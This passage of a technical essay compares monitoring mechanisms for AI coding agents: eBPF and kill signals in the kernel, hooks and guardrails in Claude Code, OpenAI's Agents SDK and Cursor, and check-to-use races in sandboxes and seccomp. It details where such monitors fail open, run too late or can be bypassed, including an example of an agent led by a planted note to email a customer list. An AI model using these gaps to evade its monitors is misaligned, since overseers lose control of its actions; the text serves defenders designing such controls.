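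Tetragon can intervene while the call is in progress. According to Tetragon's *Enforcement*, it can override a function's return value, so the function never runs and the caller usually gets an error, or it can kill the process with a signal. Tetragon's *Selectors* includes a rule that uses an override to block attempts to create a link to the user account file. The process keeps running and can respond to the error in any way.

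Tetragon performs overrides and sends kill signals in the kernel. It can also contact a web address when a rule matches, for example to alert another system, but this is slower because an ordinary program has to receive the event first. A user can therefore write two rules in the same format, on the same hook, where one prevents an action and the other only reports it.

Galletta rewrote two of Falco's standard rules and two of Tetragon's example rules for BPFence. One of the Falco rules raises an alert when an untrusted program reads passwords or keys. Galletta kept the rule's list of files but moved the check to the LSM hook for opening files, where BPFence could deny access. One of the Tetragon rules logged attempts to load new code into the kernel, and Galletta's version used the same hooks to refuse them. Both original rules already had the matching condition and lacked only a hook that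 could refuse the action or an instruction to refuse it.

Speed is little reason to choose a tool that only reports. Galletta cites a test by Jin Her and colleagues in which Tetragon slowed program startup by 9.79% and Falco by 9.96%, even though Falco only raises alerts. With either tool, the kernel runs extra code during the call, and returning a refusal from that code takes almost no additional time.

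Galletta's further claim that Tetragon cannot base a decision on earlier events is slightly too strong. A process that writes to an open file identifies it by a number, and Tetragon can store the file name for each number so that a rule about writing can refer to the name. But this only identifies the file the process is using now. To enforce "no connection after reading the customer list", Tetragon would also have to record what the process did before.

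### How Tetragon refuses a call through a kprobe

Tetragon can override kernel functions through kprobes, even though Galletta states in BPFence that kprobes make an event only observable. It does this with a special eBPF function for testing how software copes with errors. According to eBPF Docs' *Helper function bpf_override_return*, when the kernel reaches the kprobe at the start of a function, the eBPF program redirects the processor to a substitute that only returns a chosen value, so the original function does not run.

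An eBPF program can override a kernel function only if the kernel was built with a particular option enabled and its developers marked the function as one where errors may be injected. According to Tetragon, the main use is overriding system calls. On Linux 5.7 and later, Tetragon can also override the security functions that contain the LSM hooks. At most other places in the kernel, a kprobe can detect that a function is running, but eBPF can't override it.

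Keniston and colleagues describe an older method, in which developers write kernel code directly instead of using eBPF. This code can change the processor's registers so that the kernel continues running from a different point, for example to apply a bug fix. But the kernel can speed up a kprobe by replacing the breakpoint with a jump, and the change then has no effect. Unless the developer turns this optimisation off, a probe meant to divert the kernel will only observe it.

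BPFence treats every kprobe as unable to refuse a call, which seems to be a cautious default. Galletta acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that Tetragon can refuse calls as they happen. The default keeps BPFence from depending on how the kernel was built, but gives up some control on machines where overrides would work. A company that relies on Tetragon's overrides needs to check that each machine supports them for the functions it wants to block.

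### Why a killed process may still finish its call

On machines that lack a suitable LSM hook, a kill signal may not prevent an action. According to Tetragon's enforcement page, a kill signal sent during a write does not guarantee that the data stays out of the file, and users who need to stop the operation should combine the signal with an override. However, an example in Tetragon's documentation tries to prevent writes to a particular file by killing any process that attempts one.

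The kernel cannot safely end a process at an arbitrary moment. During a system call, the process is running kernel code and may hold a lock that other processes need, and nothing would release the lock if the process ended there. As Haesbaert explains, the kernel therefore marks every thread of the process to be killed and lets the current call continue. Each thread checks for the mark just before it returns from the kernel to the program's own code, and ends there. So even if the eBPF program sends the signal before the operation begins, the kernel acts on it afterwards.

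Haesbaert investigated this because Elastic's security product used LSM hooks to restrict access, but older kernels and some types of processor did not support eBPF programs on those hooks. The obvious substitute was a kill signal. In the first trial, an eBPF program sent one to any process that tried to open a certain file, and the process died as expected. Haesbaert then repeated the trial with a command that would create a new file. The kernel killed that process too, but the command still created an empty file.

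Haesbaert then tested other system calls on four file systems, the parts of the kernel that organise files on a disk or in memory. The kernel killed the process in every test. The table shows whether the operation took effect anyway.

| Operation | Btrfs, Linux 6.5.5 | tmpfs, Linux 6.5.5 | ext4, Linux 6.5.5 | XFS, Linux 6.1.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a file | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
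| Rename a file | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
| Truncate a file | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
| Change permissions | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
| Give a file a second name | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
| Create a special file, such as one for a device | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |
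| Write to a file | Took effect | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |

Writing is different because ext4, tmpfs and XFS check for a pending kill signal before they start a write, and cancel the write if there is one. Btrfs does not check, so it completes the write. The same monitor with the same rule can therefore prevent a write in one folder but not in another if the folders are on different file systems. The XFS tests ran on an older kernel and a different type of processor, so they are not perfectly comparable with the other three, but the pattern agrees with the checks Haesbaert found in the code.

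Haesbaert also tested two operations that do not involve files on a disk. Writing to a pipe, which carries data between processes, took effect on both kernels, while copying a process took effect on neither. A kill signal might therefore have helped in the BPFence case about a process that copies itself too often, but BPFence permits only an alert there because it watches copying through a tracepoint.

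These results come from two kernels, and the kernel's developers could change some of the behavior behind them. Signals wait for a safe point because of how the kernel manages its resources, and Haesbaert thinks this would be very hard to change. The developers of each file system decide whether to include the check before a write, and they could add or remove it in a later version. A company that relies on that check would need to repeat the test after each kernel update.

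If a monitor only sent a kill signal when the agent in the project folder deleted the file, the file would be lost on all four file systems. The signal kills the process that ran the command, but the agent software is usually a separate process and keeps running. It would report to the model that the command had been killed, and the model could easily conclude that the file was still there. The signal does stop the killed process from doing anything more, so it works as a very fast response to a deletion that the monitor detected but did not prevent.

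BPFence may have the same weakness. Galletta writes that the kill response blocks the offending call and ends the process, but the published outline of the generated code returns an error only for "deny" and sends a signal for "kill". The signal is enough for the SSH policy, because the process dies before the new program can execute its first instruction. A rule against deleting or truncating files would need both the signal and the error, which a single eBPF program on an LSM hook can easily provide.

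## Hooks in agent software: before the tool call, after it, or alongside it

Unlike the kernel, agent software can distinguish an outside email from other traffic to the mail server. It receives the tool call as the model wrote it, with the address, message and attachment, and can hold the call for minutes while a person or a second model reviews it. Developers can attach hooks before the tool runs, after it has run, or alongside the agent while it works. Only some of these hooks can block an action, and several let the action go ahead if the hook itself fails.

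### How a Claude Code hook refuses a tool call

Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, which covers Claude Code up to version 2.1.319, lists 33 events that can trigger a hook. The main one for prevention is PreToolUse, which occurs after the model writes a tool call and before Claude Code runs it. The hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server, a single question to a Claude model, or a second agent that reads files before it answers.

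Anthropic's script for blocking the deletion of a whole directory, for example, runs only after two checks. Claude Code first compares the tool's name with the hook's matcher, a filter that the developer has set to the shell tool. It then checks whether the command includes a deletion. If the model only calls the shell tool to run the project's tests, the script never starts. If both checks pass, Claude Code sends the script the tool's name and full input, and the script blocks the call by returning "deny" with a reason.

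The hook can also return "allow", which skips the prompt asking the user for permission; "ask", which shows that prompt; or "defer", which ends the turn so that another program can resume the call later. If several hooks disagree, "deny" takes precedence. If a script returns nothing, the call still has to pass Claude Code's ordinary permission rules. Those rules can refuse a call even after a hook has allowed it.

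A hook can also rewrite the call, for example to replace a command with a safer one. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. If the hook changes a call after the classifier approves it, the classifier has not reviewed the command that will run. Claude Code can therefore deny the changed call. The model may then submit the changed version itself for the classifier to review. Claude Code then ignores any further rewriting by the hook, so the reviewed version is the one that runs.

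A hook runs only when its filters match the tool call. On Windows, the model may run commands through a separate PowerShell tool, and a hook that names only the Bash tool doesn't run for them, so the developer has to name both. Hooks on Bash also cover commands that the model starts through the Monitor tool, but only since version 2.1.314. Anthropic calls the filter on command text "best-effort" and tells developers to use the permission rules, rather than a hook, when a prohibition must always hold.

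A developer worried about missing changes to a file can use the FileChanged event instead. It fires whenever a watched file changes on disk, whether by an editing tool, a shell command or a program outside Claude Code. Because its hook runs after the change, it cannot block anything. For a .env file, it would still report the shell edits that a hook on the editing tools misses.

### After the tool has run

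A PostToolUse hook runs immediately after a tool succeeds. If it returns the decision "block", Claude Code only adds the hook's reason next to the tool's result, so the word is misleading. The hook can also replace the result, for example to remove a password before the model reads it. Anthropic warns that replacing results can do harm, because a model that never sees an error message may continue as if nothing had gone wrong.

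The hook can still make Claude Code end the agent's work altogether by returning an instruction to stop. A related event, PostToolBatch, occurs once after all the calls in a batch have finished, and its hook can stop the loop before Claude Code contacts the model again.

This makes a waiting hook much more useful than an asynchronous one, even when both run too late to save the file. Suppose the agent in the project folder deletes the old file and a PostToolUse hook flags the deletion as suspicious. If the agent waits for the hook to finish, the halt takes effect before the model can ask to send the email. With an asynchronous hook, the model may already have sent it. The guarantee is weaker if the model requests both actions at once, as Claude can, because the email may go out while the hook is still checking the deletion.

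A hook can signal a refusal by returning exit code 2 when its process finishes, which blocks something at 16 of the 33 events. Blocking does not always restrain the agent. At the Stop event, which occurs when Claude finishes responding, it makes Claude continue working. Snowflake, a data company whose agent has hooks with many of the same names, also lets a hook block an action before a tool runs but not afterwards.

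### Hooks that Claude Code runs in the background

A developer can run a command hook in the background by setting its `async` field to true. Claude Code then ignores any refusal from the script and any instruction to stop the agent. The script can still return extra context or a message, which Claude Code passes to the model on the next conversation turn. If the session is idle, that may not happen until the user writes again. With a variant called `asyncRewake`, a script that ends with exit code 2 wakes the model immediately. In both cases, the hook influences the agent only by giving it something to read. The model may change course in response, but Claude Code does not force it to.

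Anthropic's main example is a script that runs a project's tests each time Claude writes a file. The tests may take minutes, but the script doesn't need to block the write, because a failure calls for another edit, which Claude can make once it reads the results. The same setting would warn the model about the email to the outside address only after the model had sent it.

Background hooks are not fully reliable for recording either. When Claude Code runs without a user present, it kills any asynchronous hook still running when the session ends, so a slow logging script could lose its last entries. Developers can avoid this by starting a fully detached process, which survives the session.

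A hook can also become asynchronous by accident, even with the `async` setting off, if its script leaves the decision to a background process and exits. Claude Code stops reading the hook's output shortly after the script exits, so a later refusal has no effect. The script should finish the decision before it exits and run only unrelated work, such as uploading statistics, in the background.

### What happens when a Claude Code hook breaks

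A monitor fails open if the action proceeds when the monitor crashes or times out, and it fails closed if the action is blocked. Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. If a developer mistypes the path to a PreToolUse script, the script never runs, the user sees an error notice, and the tool call continues to the permission rules.

Unix programs conventionally return exit code 1 when something fails, but Claude Code treats 1 as an error in the hook and continues with the action, unless the script also printed a valid decision. Only exit code 2 means refusal, so a script that detects a forbidden command but only returns 1 does not block it.

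Timeouts work the same way. Claude Code gives a command hook ten minutes by default, then cancels it and discards its output. For a PreToolUse hook, the tool call then continues, and Anthropic advises developers not to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate". Ten minutes is long enough for a careful check, but if the service behind the check is down, the tool call runs unchecked after a long delay.

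Since version 2.1.295, Claude Code has let developers set `onFailure` to "block" for hooks that run a command or contact a web service. It then refuses the action if the hook can't start, times out, returns invalid output or exits with any code other than 0 or 2. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving the script missing and asking Claude to list some files. Claude Code blocks the command only if the setting is on. The setting has no effect on asynchronous hooks, because the action has already gone ahead by the time they fail.

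Other parts of the same product fail closed by default. Developers who build on Anthropic's Agent SDK can write a hook as a function in their own program, and if that function times out before a tool call, Claude Code blocks the call. In auto mode, Claude Code also denies an action if the classifier is unavailable or returns an unreadable answer. The defaults probably differ because the mechanisms have different purposes. Many command hooks only format code or write logs, and few developers would want a broken formatter to stop all work, whereas the classifier exists only to decide whether an action may proceed. A company that writes its security policy as a command hook gets the same fail-open default as a formatter unless it changes the setting.

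### OpenAI's guardrails run alongside the agent by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK is a toolkit for developers building their own agents. Its checks are called guardrails, and an input guardrail examines the user's request. For example, a customer support agent might have a guardrail that uses a second model to check whether the user wants help with maths homework. If so, the guardrail trips and the SDK halts the run with an error.

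According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, which describes the JavaScript version of the SDK, an input guardrail runs at the same time as the agent unless the developer chooses otherwise. This saves time, but the agent may already have run tools when the guardrail trips. If the guardrail takes three seconds to trip and the agent cancels a customer's order after two, the SDK halts the run one second later, but the order stays cancelled. By default, then, an input guardrail is an asynchronous hook that can stop only what the agent has not yet done.

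Setting `runInParallel` to false makes the SDK finish the check before it calls the model, so no tool can run first. The Python version added an equivalent setting in version 0.6.0 in 2025, after users reported that tools had run even though a guardrail had tripped. The JavaScript version still runs the check in parallel by default, though someone who reads only the word "guardrail" could easily assume that it blocks the agent.

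Even in blocking mode, the guardrail checks only the user's first request, before the model has chosen a tool, so it examines none of the agent's actions. In the project folder example, the user asks the agent to tidy up, which any reasonable guardrail would approve. The instruction to email the customer list comes later, from a note the agent reads while working. OpenAI also says that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so they do not check what one agent asks another to do.

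Output guardrails have the opposite limitation. They examine the last agent's final answer and can prevent it from reaching the user, but by then the agent has finished using its tools. If the answer reveals that the agent emailed the customer list, the guardrail can block the answer, but the email has already been sent.

#### Checks on individual tools

Tool guardrails come closest to PreToolUse. A developer attaches one to a tool, and it runs every time the agent calls that tool. In one of OpenAI's examples, the guardrail searches the input for text that looks like a secret key. If it finds any, the SDK skips the call and returns a message telling the model to remove the secret. A guardrail can also halt the whole run instead. A second type runs after the tool and can replace its output, but it has the same limitation as a PostToolUse hook.

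These guardrails apply only to function tools, which developers define in their own code. They don't apply to tools that OpenAI hosts, or to the SDK's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. OpenAI's Japanese edition of the page also excludes handoffs, in which one agent passes the task to another, and notes that developers can't yet attach tool guardrails directly when they turn an agent into a tool. An agent with network access can therefore bypass the mail tool's guardrail by sending the customer list from the shell.

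OpenAI recommends human approval instead for shell commands and edits. When the run pauses, it returns the pending calls and its saved state. The developer's application can store that state and resume from it later, so a reviewer can take a day to decide without any process having to keep running.

An approval of this kind fails closed without any special setting, because the tool doesn't run if the reviewer never answers. It takes far more time than an automatic check, and it helps only if the reviewer reads the request before approving it.

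Guardrails leave developers more room for error because a guardrail is a function the developer writes, and it refuses when its own check crashes only if the developer wrote it to do so. For agents that do cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed if a review times out or becomes unavailable. Yet in October 2025, a separate OpenAI library, also called Guardrails, failed open by default. If a guardrail could not run, for instance because the developer had named a model that doesn't exist, the library reported that the guardrail had not tripped and let the run continue. OpenAI called this setting "Fail-Safe Mode".

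### Cursor's hooks and the answer "ask"

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor's *Hooks* describes events before and after shell commands, MCP tool calls and other tool use. A script attached to a "before" event can return "deny" to block the action. As in Claude Code, exit code 2 also blocks the action, while most other failures let it proceed. Developers can set `failClosed` to true so that these failures block the action too, which Cursor recommends for hooks that protect MCP tools.

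Whether a hook runs "before" an action depends on which effect the developer cares about. Cursor's hook for reading files receives the file's full contents, so the editor has already read the file from the disk, but the hook can still keep the contents from the model. This is early enough if the developer is worried that a password might reach the company that runs the model.

Other hooks run before an action but can't block it. For example, a hook that runs just before Cursor summarises a long conversation can't prevent the summary. When a session starts, Cursor launches the hook without waiting for a reply. It accepts a reply telling it not to continue, but starts the session anyway.

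The answer "ask", which should prompt the user to approve the action, has been even less reliable. Cursor accepts it from the general hook on tool use but does not enforce it. In the forum thread *beforeShellExecution returns permission*, from spring 2026, a user reported that a shell command had run although the hook had returned "ask". Cursor replied that this was a known bug affecting every way of running shell commands and recommended "deny" until the company fixed it. A few months later, ragnoroct asked in *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks* for answers that would override the user's other settings, and learned that Cursor still respected only "deny" from the general hook. When an agent tries to start a second agent, however, Cursor treats "ask" as a refusal.

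This fault is easy to overlook because the hook runs at the right moment, Cursor waits for it, and it returns a valid answer that should pause the action. A developer would discover the problem only by testing a command that should trigger a prompt.

A user of Cursor 2.5.17 reported a similar problem in the thread *beforeShellExecution hook*. A script meant to refuse a command returned a malformed answer, and Cursor ran the command. The user's remedy was to build the answer with a tool that always produces valid output. Cursor agreed in its reply that failing open was "the wrong default" for hooks that enforce security. According to the current documentation, failing open is still the default, but with `failClosed` a malformed answer leads to a refusal.

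Whether a hook runs also depends on where the agent runs. Agents on Cursor's cloud machines sometimes start in a read-only environment where hooks don't run, so a hook meant to keep certain files from the model gives no protection until the agent gets a writable environment. The specific hook for MCP tools isn't available in cloud agents. A company that uses it to check outgoing email would have to move the check to the general tool-use hook, which Cursor supports in the cloud.

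### Elastic's collector: a hook that could refuse but only records

The software company Elastic gave hundreds of developers access to coding agents and then realised it had no record of what the agents did. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes the collector it built on Cursor's hooks, a script of about 280 lines. The company began rolling out the script to its developers in May 2026, and in roughly two months it recorded more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines.

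Elastic attached the script to several blocking hooks, although it did not intend to block anything. The hook before a shell command reports the command before it runs, and the hook before a file is read is the only one Cursor offers for reading. Cursor pauses the action at each of these hooks and waits for a response. The script reads the event and immediately answers "allow" before writing its log entry. Elastic compares the script to a flight recorder and says the first aim was to see what agents did without disrupting anyone's work, since people uninstall tools that slow them down.

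Because the script answers before it writes the log entry, a crash between the two steps lets the command run with no record of it. Writing the entry first would have ensured that no command ran before the script had recorded it, but it would have added a short delay, and a full disk might have held up a developer. Elastic chose the order that never holds up the agent, so it gave up the ability to veto commands and some certainty that the log is complete. This is a reasonable choice for studying what agents do across a company, but it would be a poor one if another monitor used the log to decide whether to allow the next action, because the log might not yet contain the previous one.

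The record showed that agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, which surprised the team. They also connected to more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which only one or two people used. Elastic's security staff can search for agents that opened files likely to contain passwords. Agents constantly open such files for ordinary reasons, so the useful sign is a change in the pattern, such as twenty reads in an hour on a machine that normally has four a day. All of this is detection, and a person has to run the search or look at a dashboard.

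Elastic could turn parts of the collector into a gate by replacing "allow" with a rule, and says it may add targeted controls later. Its rollout suggests that a gate would also need more reliable deployment. Cursor did not load the new hooks until each user restarted it, so Elastic's deployment tools reported success while no events arrived. On some machines the script could not start because its path contained a space. These faults only cause missing data when the hooks are used for recording, but with a gate they would mean that nothing was checked. Setting `failClosed` would not help on a machine where Cursor had not loaded the hook. Elastic also notes that a developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks, though a machine that stays active but sends no events would attract attention.

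A recording hook that always returns "allow" may still affect which actions the agent can take. Cursor runs every matching hook and, when their responses conflict, follows the one from the higher-priority source. Company-wide hooks have the highest priority, and Elastic installed its collector at that level on macOS. Read literally, Cursor's rule would let the collector's "allow" override a "deny" from a project's own hook. The forum replies suggest otherwise, since they describe "deny" as the only response that has an effect. A company that uses both company-wide and project hooks should still test them together.

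The table compares the main hooks in the three products, with Elastic's use of Cursor's shell hook in the last row.

| Product | Hook | Does the action wait? | Can the hook refuse it? | What happens if the hook fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | PreToolUse, command or web service | Yes | Yes | The call continues to the permission rules, unless `onFailure` is "block" |
| Claude Code | PreToolUse, function in the Agent SDK | Yes | Yes | A timeout blocks the call |
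| Claude Code | PostToolUse | No, but the agent's next step does | No, though it can stop the agent | The agent continues |
| Claude Code | Any hook with `async` | No | No | The agent continues |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrail, parallel (default) | No | Only if the tool has not yet run | The developer can write it to halt the run |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Input guardrail, blocking | Yes, the whole run waits | Only by refusing the whole run | The developer can write it to halt the run |
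| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool guardrail before a function tool | Yes | Yes | The developer can write it to refuse |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Human approval | Yes | Yes | The call does not run until someone answers |
| Cursor | Before a shell command or MCP tool | Yes | Yes, with "deny" | The action proceeds, unless `failClosed` is true |
| Cursor | After a shell command or MCP tool | No | No | The action has already happened |
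| Cursor | Start of a session | No | No | The session starts anyway |
| Cursor with Elastic's collector | Before a shell command | Yes, briefly | It could, but always answers "allow" | The command runs and the log may lack an entry |

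## Race conditions: when the action changes after it was checked

Even when an action waits for the monitor's approval, a check-to-use race can cause the system to carry out a different action from the one approved. Agent developers have only begun to study these races, but operating-system researchers have known about them for decades. Janus, the sandbox that Garfinkel rebuilt, shows how they arise.

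### How Janus holds a system call

Janus has two parts. A small module inside the kernel intercepts system calls, and an ordinary program outside the kernel, the monitor, decides what to do about them. At the start, the monitor reads a policy that lists the files and network resources the untrusted program may use. It then creates a new process, which gives up everything it has open, and attaches itself to that process. Only after this does the process start the untrusted program. Garfinkel follows a request to open a file through five steps:

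1. The program makes the system call, and the processor switches to the kernel.
2. A hook at the kernel's entry point passes control to the Janus module, because opening a file is a sensitive call.
3. The module puts the calling process to sleep and notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor asks the module for the details, compares them with the policy and returns its decision.
5. If the decision is to allow the call, the kernel resumes it as normal. Otherwise the kernel abandons the call, and the program gets an error.

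Janus checks each attempt to open a file but not each later read or write, so the process does not have to wait for a check at every read. When a process successfully opens a file, it gets a descriptor, a number that stands for the open file. The process starts with almost no descriptors, so it can only use files whose opening Janus has checked.

The call waits for the monitor, which can refuse it. But some time passes after the monitor checks the call and before the kernel opens the file.

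### What can change between the check and the use

Suppose the agent in the project folder runs a command to delete `old/summary.txt`. Here, `old` is a symbolic link, a file system entry that redirects to another folder. A scheduled job updates the link after the command is checked but before the file is deleted.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| *t*₁ | The monitor finds that `old` leads to last year's drafts and approves the deletion |
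| Between *t*₁ and *t*₂ | The scheduled job redirects `old` to this year's contracts |
| *t*₂ | The kernel resumes the call and deletes the summary of the contracts |

The monitor approves a call based on the effect it would have in the system's state at the time of the check, but the kernel executes the call later, when that state may have changed. The approval is useful only if the call has the same effect in both states.

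Pausing the caller during the check does not guarantee that the action executed is the one that was checked, because everything else on the machine keeps running, including other threads of the same program that share its memory. A faster monitor shortens the time in which the action can change but does not eliminate it. The policy may also allow the change itself. For example, a monitor may have good reason to approve a deletion, and the policy may also allow another job to update a link, even though that update can change what gets deleted.

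Garfinkel lists the kinds of shared state that can change in this gap:

- **Links.** Another process can redirect a symbolic link after the monitor has looked up where it leads.
- **Directories.** A program may give a file's location relative to its current directory, and if another process moves that directory, the same text can lead to a different file.
- **Arguments in memory.** The kernel reads a file name from the program's memory only when it needs it, so anything else that shares the memory can alter the name after the check.
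- **Data shared by threads.** Threads can share a current directory and a table of descriptors, so one thread can change what another thread's approved call refers to.

Researchers have exploited such races against security tools in real use. The faults were also slow to become known. Garfinkel's list of them appeared seven years after the first version of Janus.

### Copying the request and resolving its names

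Plain numbers are safe from this race because the kernel copies them as soon as a call begins. For a file name, the program passes only a pointer, the address in its memory where the text starts. The Janus module copies the text into a protected buffer in the kernel and redirects the pointer to the copy. The monitor reads this copy at *t*₁ and the kernel reads it at *t*₂.

The copying takes up about a quarter of the module's code, since the code has to specify which arguments of each call are pointers and what they point to. It also creates a new danger, because Janus has to let the kernel accept a program's arguments from kernel memory. If the module failed to redirect a pointer, the program might gain access to that memory. An earlier version of Janus kept the copies in a read-only area of the program's own memory. That needed less kernel code, but Janus had to guard every call that could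 make the area writable again.

Even when a name has been copied so that it cannot change, the file it leads to still can. Janus has the kernel convert each name into a full path from the top of the file system before the monitor sees it, so that moving the current directory makes no difference. The monitor used to do this conversion itself and got some cases wrong. Having the kernel do it also removed several hundred lines of code.

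Links remain a problem because however often Janus repeats the conversion, any folder in the full path can become a link afterward. Garfinkel tried three successive rules to restrict what programs could do with links, and found a gap in each. Janus's only remedy for threads was to refuse programs that used them. Relatively few Linux programs used threads in 2003, but the same restriction today would exclude much of the software that agents run.

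### Letting a trusted process do the work

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum (2004), in *Ostia*, blamed these remaining races on the basic design of Janus, which they call filtering. The monitor only approves or denies each call, and the program's own call goes ahead if approved. Their new sandbox, Ostia, instead uses a trusted helper process that both checks the request and carries it out. The paper calls this helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.

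A small kernel module blocks every call that would give the program direct access to a file or the network. Code that Ostia loads into the program's memory turns such a call into a message to the helper. The helper checks the message against the policy, opens the file itself, and passes the descriptor back. The program then reads and writes the file directly.

The helper works from its own copy of the request, which the program cannot alter, and has its own current directory and descriptor table. The two still share the file system, so a carelessly written helper would be vulnerable to the same race over links as Janus. The helper can prevent this with long-known techniques for opening files safely, for example following the path one folder at a time and checking each link. A filtering sandbox cannot use such techniques, because the untrusted program chooses how to open its files.

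Ostia can therefore run programs with several threads. It also needs much less code in the kernel, about 200 lines compared with 1,400 for Janus, and Garfinkel and colleagues wrote that part in a few days instead of many weeks. But the helper has to reproduce the program's context, including its current directory and its user's permissions. The kernel module handles the call that starts a new program, because that call replaces the calling process with the new program, which the helper cannot do on its behalf.

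Each request also takes longer. On a laptop of the time, opening a file took about 4 microseconds without a sandbox, 20 under Janus and 31 under Ostia. This delay hardly matters for most programs. Serving web pages, decompressing a file and encoding music each slowed by less than 1% under either sandbox. Building a program from its source code, which opens many files, took 8% longer under Janus and 25% longer under Ostia. The build test is probably the fairest comparison for a coding agent, which constantly builds and tests software.

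Under heavy load, the order reverses. When 100 processes shared the work of opening and closing a million files, Janus took 376 seconds and Ostia took 32. Janus sent every request through one monitor, while Ostia gave each process its own helper. Ostia needs separate helpers because a helper that carries out an operation must also wait for it to finish. A single shared helper could get stuck waiting for a message from a second program, which could not send it until that helper was free.

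### Checking at the object itself

LSM hooks, which let a kernel monitor refuse an operation, close the gap between check and use by moving the check as close as possible to the use. In *Linux Security Modules*, Wright, Cowan and colleagues (2002) rejected putting these hooks at the system call entry point, partly because checks there can be subject to races. Instead, the kernel looks up the file, makes its ordinary permission checks, and calls the hook just before it accesses the file. It passes the hook its internal record of the file rather than the file's name.

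The kernel then uses the record it has already found instead of looking up the name again, so it acts on the same file the hook checked. If the scheduled job redirects `old` before the lookup, the hook receives the contracts folder and can refuse the deletion. If the job runs after the lookup, the kernel deletes the draft, as intended.

This approach requires changing the kernel itself. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, insisted that the change be simple and efficient, so the designers limited it to what access control needed. In their tests, the time to build a Linux kernel rose by at most 0.3%. A web server accepted 5 to 7% fewer connections per second, mainly because of hooks tied to the network filter. The bigger drawback for AI oversight is that the check has to run inside the kernel, which rules out consulting a person or a second model.

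These hooks also protect only the object passed to them, so they would not stop a routine job from deleting the file's backup before the file itself is deleted.

### Seccomp filters see the call but not the file name

Seccomp, the system call filter built into Linux, avoids the race by checking only values that the kernel has already copied. Before a system call runs, the kernel passes a small filter program the number that identifies the call and the values of its arguments. The filter can allow the call, refuse it or kill the process. If an argument is a pointer, the filter receives the address but cannot read the data stored there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, this restriction makes check-to-use races over arguments impossible in seccomp filters.

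A filter can therefore stop an agent's commands from deleting files altogether, but it cannot protect the customer list while allowing old drafts to be deleted, because it cannot read the file name that the call points to. It can stop a process from creating network sockets, but it cannot tell one destination from another, because the address is also behind a pointer. The Linux kernel documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is meant to reduce the number of kernel functions a program can reach, and sandbox developers should combine it with other controls, such as a Linux Security Module (LSM).

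The restriction has become more of a nuisance over time because some newer system calls collect their options in a structure in memory and pass a pointer to it, so the filter cannot read even the options. *Seccomp and deep argument inspection* (Edge, 2020) describes kernel developer Kees Cook's plan to copy the structure once, so that the filter and the kernel would read the same copy. This is the same remedy as in Janus, and it also makes the kernel more complex. Such structures can contain further pointers, and Torvalds refused to make seccomp "incredibly more complicated" to follow them. Sarai later presented a fuller version of the plan in *seccomp and pointers*, but it was still a proposal for a few calls, and Sarai thought a general solution was probably not achievable with the simple language that filters use.

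### Why seccomp notification cannot enforce a policy

Since version 5.0, Linux has let a filter hand a call over to another process, the supervisor. The kernel puts the calling thread to sleep and notifies the supervisor, which, unlike the filter, can read the file name from the program's memory. The supervisor can take any amount of time to reply. This mechanism looks almost exactly like Janus, but according to the official manual page, Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, it "can not be used to implement a security policy".

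The supervisor can reply in two ways. It can return a result of its own choosing, such as an error, which the kernel passes to the program without executing the call, so refusals are reliable. Since Linux 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to continue. The kernel then executes the original call and reads the file name from the program's memory again, but another thread may have changed the name while the supervisor was deciding. The supervisor therefore can't reliably enforce a policy that allows some files and not others, because a call it approved for one file may act on another.

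According to the kernel documentation, supervisors should copy all the arguments into their own memory before they decide. This keeps a supervisor from reading one name early in its check and a different one later. But the kernel doesn't use the supervisor's copy, so the arguments it acts on can still differ from the ones checked. In Janus, the kernel and the monitor both used the copy, a step that seccomp notification lacks.

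In *Seccomp Notify*, Brauner explains why such a mechanism is useful. Brauner added the reply that continues a call, and works on LXD, a program that manages containers. A container is a group of processes that Linux isolates from the rest of the machine. The kernel does not let a program in an ordinary container attach a disk, because it has no way to check whether the disk is safe. But an administrator can tell LXD that a container may use a particular disk. When a program in that container tries to attach the disk, LXD receives the notification, checks the administrator's instructions, attaches the disk itself and reports success.

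LXD needed the second reply because a seccomp filter cannot read what type of file system the program wants to attach. The filter therefore also passes LXD harmless requests that the container could have completed alone, and LXD tells the kernel to continue with those. If the program alters such a request in the meantime, the kernel still applies its usual restrictions to the altered version, so the program gets nothing it couldn't have requested directly.

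So the mechanism is meant for supervisors that grant a program more than the kernel would, whereas a company that monitors an agent usually wants to grant less. For a supervisor that intends to continue calls, Linux man-pages require that the kernel or some other mechanism would block the call if the program changed it into something dangerous. There are further conditions:

- After reading the program's memory, the supervisor must confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses what it read. A signal can interrupt the call, and the program may then reuse that memory for something else.
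- The supervisor must never write to the program's memory.
- The program's existing filters must prevent it from installing a new filter that overrides the notification.

Brauner states the ban slightly more narrowly, applying it to calls that read their arguments through pointers. The manual's broader version is safer, because even a plain number can be a file descriptor, and another thread may change which file it refers to.

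A supervisor that never let an intercepted call continue would avoid the race over arguments. It could check its own copy of the file name, open the file itself and, since Linux 5.9, place the descriptor directly in the program's file descriptor table. This is Ostia's design with newer kernel features, and it would share Ostia's drawback that the supervisor must carry out every intercepted call correctly on the program's behalf.

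#### An attempt to repair it

In May 2026, Wang (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 0/3] seccomp*, proposed adding the missing step. The kernel would take a snapshot of the arguments, the supervisor would check it, and the continued call would use the snapshot instead of the program's memory. Brauner (2026), in *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp*, rejected the design the next day as "just not acceptable at all". The design would have required the kernel's ordinary code for reading file names to check for a snapshot each time. Wang conceded in the same *[RFC PATCH 1/3] seccomp* discussion that changing every place that needed this check would not scale.

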